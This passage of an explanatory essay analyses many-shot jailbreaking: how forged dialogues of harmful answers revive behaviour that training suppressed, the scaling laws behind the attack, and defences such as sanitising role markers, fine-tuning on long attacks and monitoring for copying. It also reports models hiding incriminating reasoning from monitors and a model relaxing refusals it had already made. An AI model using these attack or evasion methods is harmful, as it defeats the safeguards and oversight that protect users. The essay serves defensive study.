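Suppose training raises C by 10%. If α is 0.08, roughly the highest value consistent with the published graph for harmful requests, the attacker needs about 3.3 times as many examples (1.1^12.5). An attack that used 205 would need about 675. That increase might stop the attack on a model with a short context window, but windows have grown by far more than a factor of three. The attacker can also combine the examples with another jailbreak, such as telling the model how to begin its answer, which lowers the intercept again. A defence that works at every length has to reduce the exponent or raise K.

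The intercept might have risen only because reinforcement learning made the model more confident in general, which would raise the NLL of any answer it wouldn't normally choose. To check, the researchers adjusted the model's confidence with a setting called temperature. Even the best setting reversed only a small part of the increase.

They then trained models on the attack itself. In the supervised version, they trained the model to give harmless replies to attacks with up to ten examples, then tested it on attacks with up to 30. The intercept rose again and the exponent stayed about the same. Targeted reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model had the same result.

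The supervised training did have one effect on learning from examples. Before it, examples of harmless answers made further harmless answers more likely. Afterwards they made almost no difference, presumably because the model had already learned in training what they showed. Examples of harmful answers still made harmful answers more likely, so the training had not disabled in-context learning in general.

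A higher intercept with the same exponent is what counting predicts if training raises A. But inference can also produce a delay.

### Suppressed behaviour that examples bring back

The Bayesian formula of Arora and colleagues shows how long that delay would be. With two tasks, one harmful and one safe, the probability of another harmful answer after n harmful examples is

P = [ρ × H^(rn+1) + (1 − ρ) × S^(rn+1)] ÷ [ρ × H^(rn) + (1 − ρ) × S^(rn)]

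Here ρ is the prior probability of the harmful task. A harmful answer has probability H under that task and S under the safe one. The efficiency r lets an example carry more or less evidence than a single ideal observation. With r = 1, H = 0.95, S = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, the formula gives the same chances of a hostile answer as in the earlier example of the contemptuous speaker.

Training could lower ρ without changing H, so that the model rarely chooses the harmful task but still knows how to do it. In that case, a few more examples are enough to bring the behaviour back. The table shows how many examples make a hostile answer more likely than not before and after three kinds of training:

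| What training changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counter: p0 falls from 1% to 0.01% | 10 | 10 |
| Counter: A rises from 10 to 100 | 10 | 99 |
| Task inference: ρ falls from 1% to 0.01% | 2 | 4 |

Raising A multiplies the number of examples needed, while lowering ρ adds a roughly fixed number. Anil's team found parallel lines on log-log plots, which imply multiplication and so look more like counting. But Bigelow and colleagues' formula, in which later examples add less evidence than earlier ones, can also produce large delays. With the values used earlier, doubling the initial log-odds against a persona from 4 to 8 raises the crossover from 16 examples to 64.

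Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial text from five hidden processes, then tried to suppress four of them. One method was supervised fine-tuning on text from the remaining process only. Small amounts of fine-tuning greatly changed the prior probability the models gave each process, but not their knowledge of the processes, so examples in the prompt could still revive the suppressed ones. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to shift the prior.

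The other method was preference training, which taught the models to favour the output from the chosen process in each pair. This changed more of what the models knew. It even made them worse at predicting text from the chosen process, a known problem with this kind of training. A defence that removes knowledge can therefore damage behaviour that developers want to keep.

The researchers also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions. According to the fitted formula, this training lowered the prior probability of harmful answers and of three malign personality traits. But with enough examples, their inferred probability still approached 100%. Arora and colleagues suggest that post-training may use too little computation, compared with pre-training, to change more than the prior.

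This interpretation depends on the Bayesian formula being the right one. After both kinds of training on artificial text, the logistic curve, which includes smoothed counting as a special case, had a slightly lower average error than the Bayesian formula. A drop in ρ under one formula could therefore be a rise in A under another. Under either interpretation, post-training left the model able to behave harmfully.

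### Cleaning role labels and training on long attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery had more success with Llama 3.1 8B. Their simplest defence, input sanitisation, removes the special markers for the user's and assistant's turns from user input. An attacker then has to invent labels, such as "(Assistant)", to make the forged dialogue look like a conversation.

Their other defence was to fine-tune the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks containing up to 65 bad answers, half with standard markers and half with invented ones, and each ended in an appropriate reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve useful in-context learning.

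The table shows how often the model gave an inappropriate reply in the longest attacks, averaged over two judge models. The attacks contained 48 examples, except those for the third set of harmful requests, which contained 28.

| Attack | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
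| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Sanitisation stopped almost all the harmful compliance but not the insults. Copying and inference both predict some benefit. If the model's real reply still follows the standard marker, a model that copies can no longer find an exact match for that marker in the examples. The forged dialogue also looks less like a record of the Assistant's own behaviour and more like a pasted document, and harmful answers presented that way have much less effect, at least on Gemini.

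Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that part of sanitisation's benefit comes from the small model's trouble with unfamiliar labels. If they are right, sanitisation might protect a larger model less.

Fine-tuning worked on all four sets and also flattened the power law, which Anil's training had not done. For insults, the slope changed from −0.013 to 0.001, so additional examples no longer helped the attacker. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope was still −0.011. The researchers estimated from that slope that jailbreaks would begin again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the model's context window.

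They attribute the flatter slope to the invented labels in their training data. The length of the training attacks may be at least as important. They trained on attacks as long as any in the test, whereas Anil's team trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30. A model can learn to resist attacks of every length it has seen without learning to resist longer ones. Training Llama on short attacks and testing it on long ones, with invented labels in both, would show which explanation is right.

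The defence did generalise to harmful requests from new sources. The fine-tuned model also resisted attacks using the second and third sets of requests, which came from sources the researchers hadn't used for training.

Fine-tuning did little harm to ordinary use. The fine-tuned model could still learn from examples to label each digit in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even. Its average score on a test of conversation fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, which was not a statistically significant change. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. But in long, friendly conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one, apparently because the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists.

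Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to make the model better at recognising who had written each part of a prompt. They added vectors to its internal state that marked text as the user's or the assistant's, but these either had too little effect to stop the attack or also disrupted normal in-context learning. In another version of the fine-tuning, they trained the model to predict some of the fake assistant's answers as well as its own final reply, hoping to sharpen the distinction between them. This flattened the slopes very well, but they abandoned it because the model might also learn the harmful behaviour.

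### Monitoring and the copying that users need

A monitor can detect signs of copying without interpreting the text's meaning. It can flag a message that contains dozens of question-and-answer pairs, or measure how much of a reply's wording appeared earlier in the context. Anil and colleagues point out that an attacker can change the dialogue's format to avoid a check for standard labels, so the monitor should look for repetition in general.

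The same monitor would miss a persona that the model inferred from a short biography. To catch that, a developer could periodically copy the conversation, add a question on an unrelated subject to the copy, and compare the answer with the model's usual one. Ding and colleagues measured drift in coding sessions in essentially this way.

For agents, the monitor also has to check actions, because an agent that works out how to exploit a scorer may not reveal this in its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The card also describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use the model with tools.

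Blocking all copying would make a model much less useful. A lawyer may need an exact quotation from a contract, and a programmer needs the same variable names throughout a file. When Feucht and colleagues disabled token-copying heads, one model paraphrased a passage it was supposed to repeat. A filter that rejected every repetitive prompt would also reject a company's prompt containing 50 sample replies that show its preferred format.

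Anil and colleagues warn that if jailbreaking uses the same circuits as ordinary in-context learning, it may be hard to stop jailbreaking without damaging that learning. The odd-and-even test suggests that training can be selective, though it covers only one simple task. Defences against inference should also be selective, since a novelist may want a model to infer a villain's character from a few pages of dialogue. The model should then write as the villain without giving real help with the villain's crimes.

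### How current models perform

Recent models resist many attacks well, but developers' tests differ from many-shot jailbreaking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes conversations in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers towards harm. The tested model writes its own earlier replies, so the attacker can't forge hundreds of compliant answers, as in many-shot jailbreaking. The card's table of contents lists no separate many-shot test.

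Anthropic tested the model with and without the system prompt it uses on claude.ai, which includes safety instructions. It left out the extra safeguards that normally surround the model. Each score is the share of prompts or conversations that the model handled safely. Each conversation test has its own marking scheme, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | No system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
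|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Conversations about child safety | 84% | 100% |
| Conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |

As with Claude 2.0, written instructions made a large difference. But they also change the model's first replies, which then become part of the context, so the system prompt may help partly by giving the model better answers to copy. Researchers could separate this from the prompt's direct effect by using the same fixed conversation with and without the system prompt and scoring only the last reply.

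Anthropic's reviewers found that the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn". Copying its own refusals should have made it more consistent, so something else must have outweighed this effect. One candidate is the user's changing explanation of the request's purpose. The model was slightly more willing than its predecessor to voice an extremist persona when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic has since released a newer version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

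OpenAI's attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and the model must resist every attempt within a fixed budget to pass. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would resist all of a hundred only 37% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that differed considerably from those used in its training.

OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate a newer model's advantage, because attackers often develop their prompts against older models. Astra also resisted 99.99% of attempts to make it override higher-priority instructions. That matters for defences against inference, because a warning or system prompt only helps if the model keeps following it.

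Long conversations still seem riskier than single requests. Cisco, which sells security products, found that attack success rates rose from 2.19% in a single turn to 11.16% over several turns for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Repeated attempts could explain these increases even if harmful context doesn't build up. About five independent attempts at Claude's single-turn rate, or ten at GPT-5.4's, would produce the same increase. Testers could separate the two explanations by comparing attempts within one long conversation with the same number of attempts in fresh conversations.
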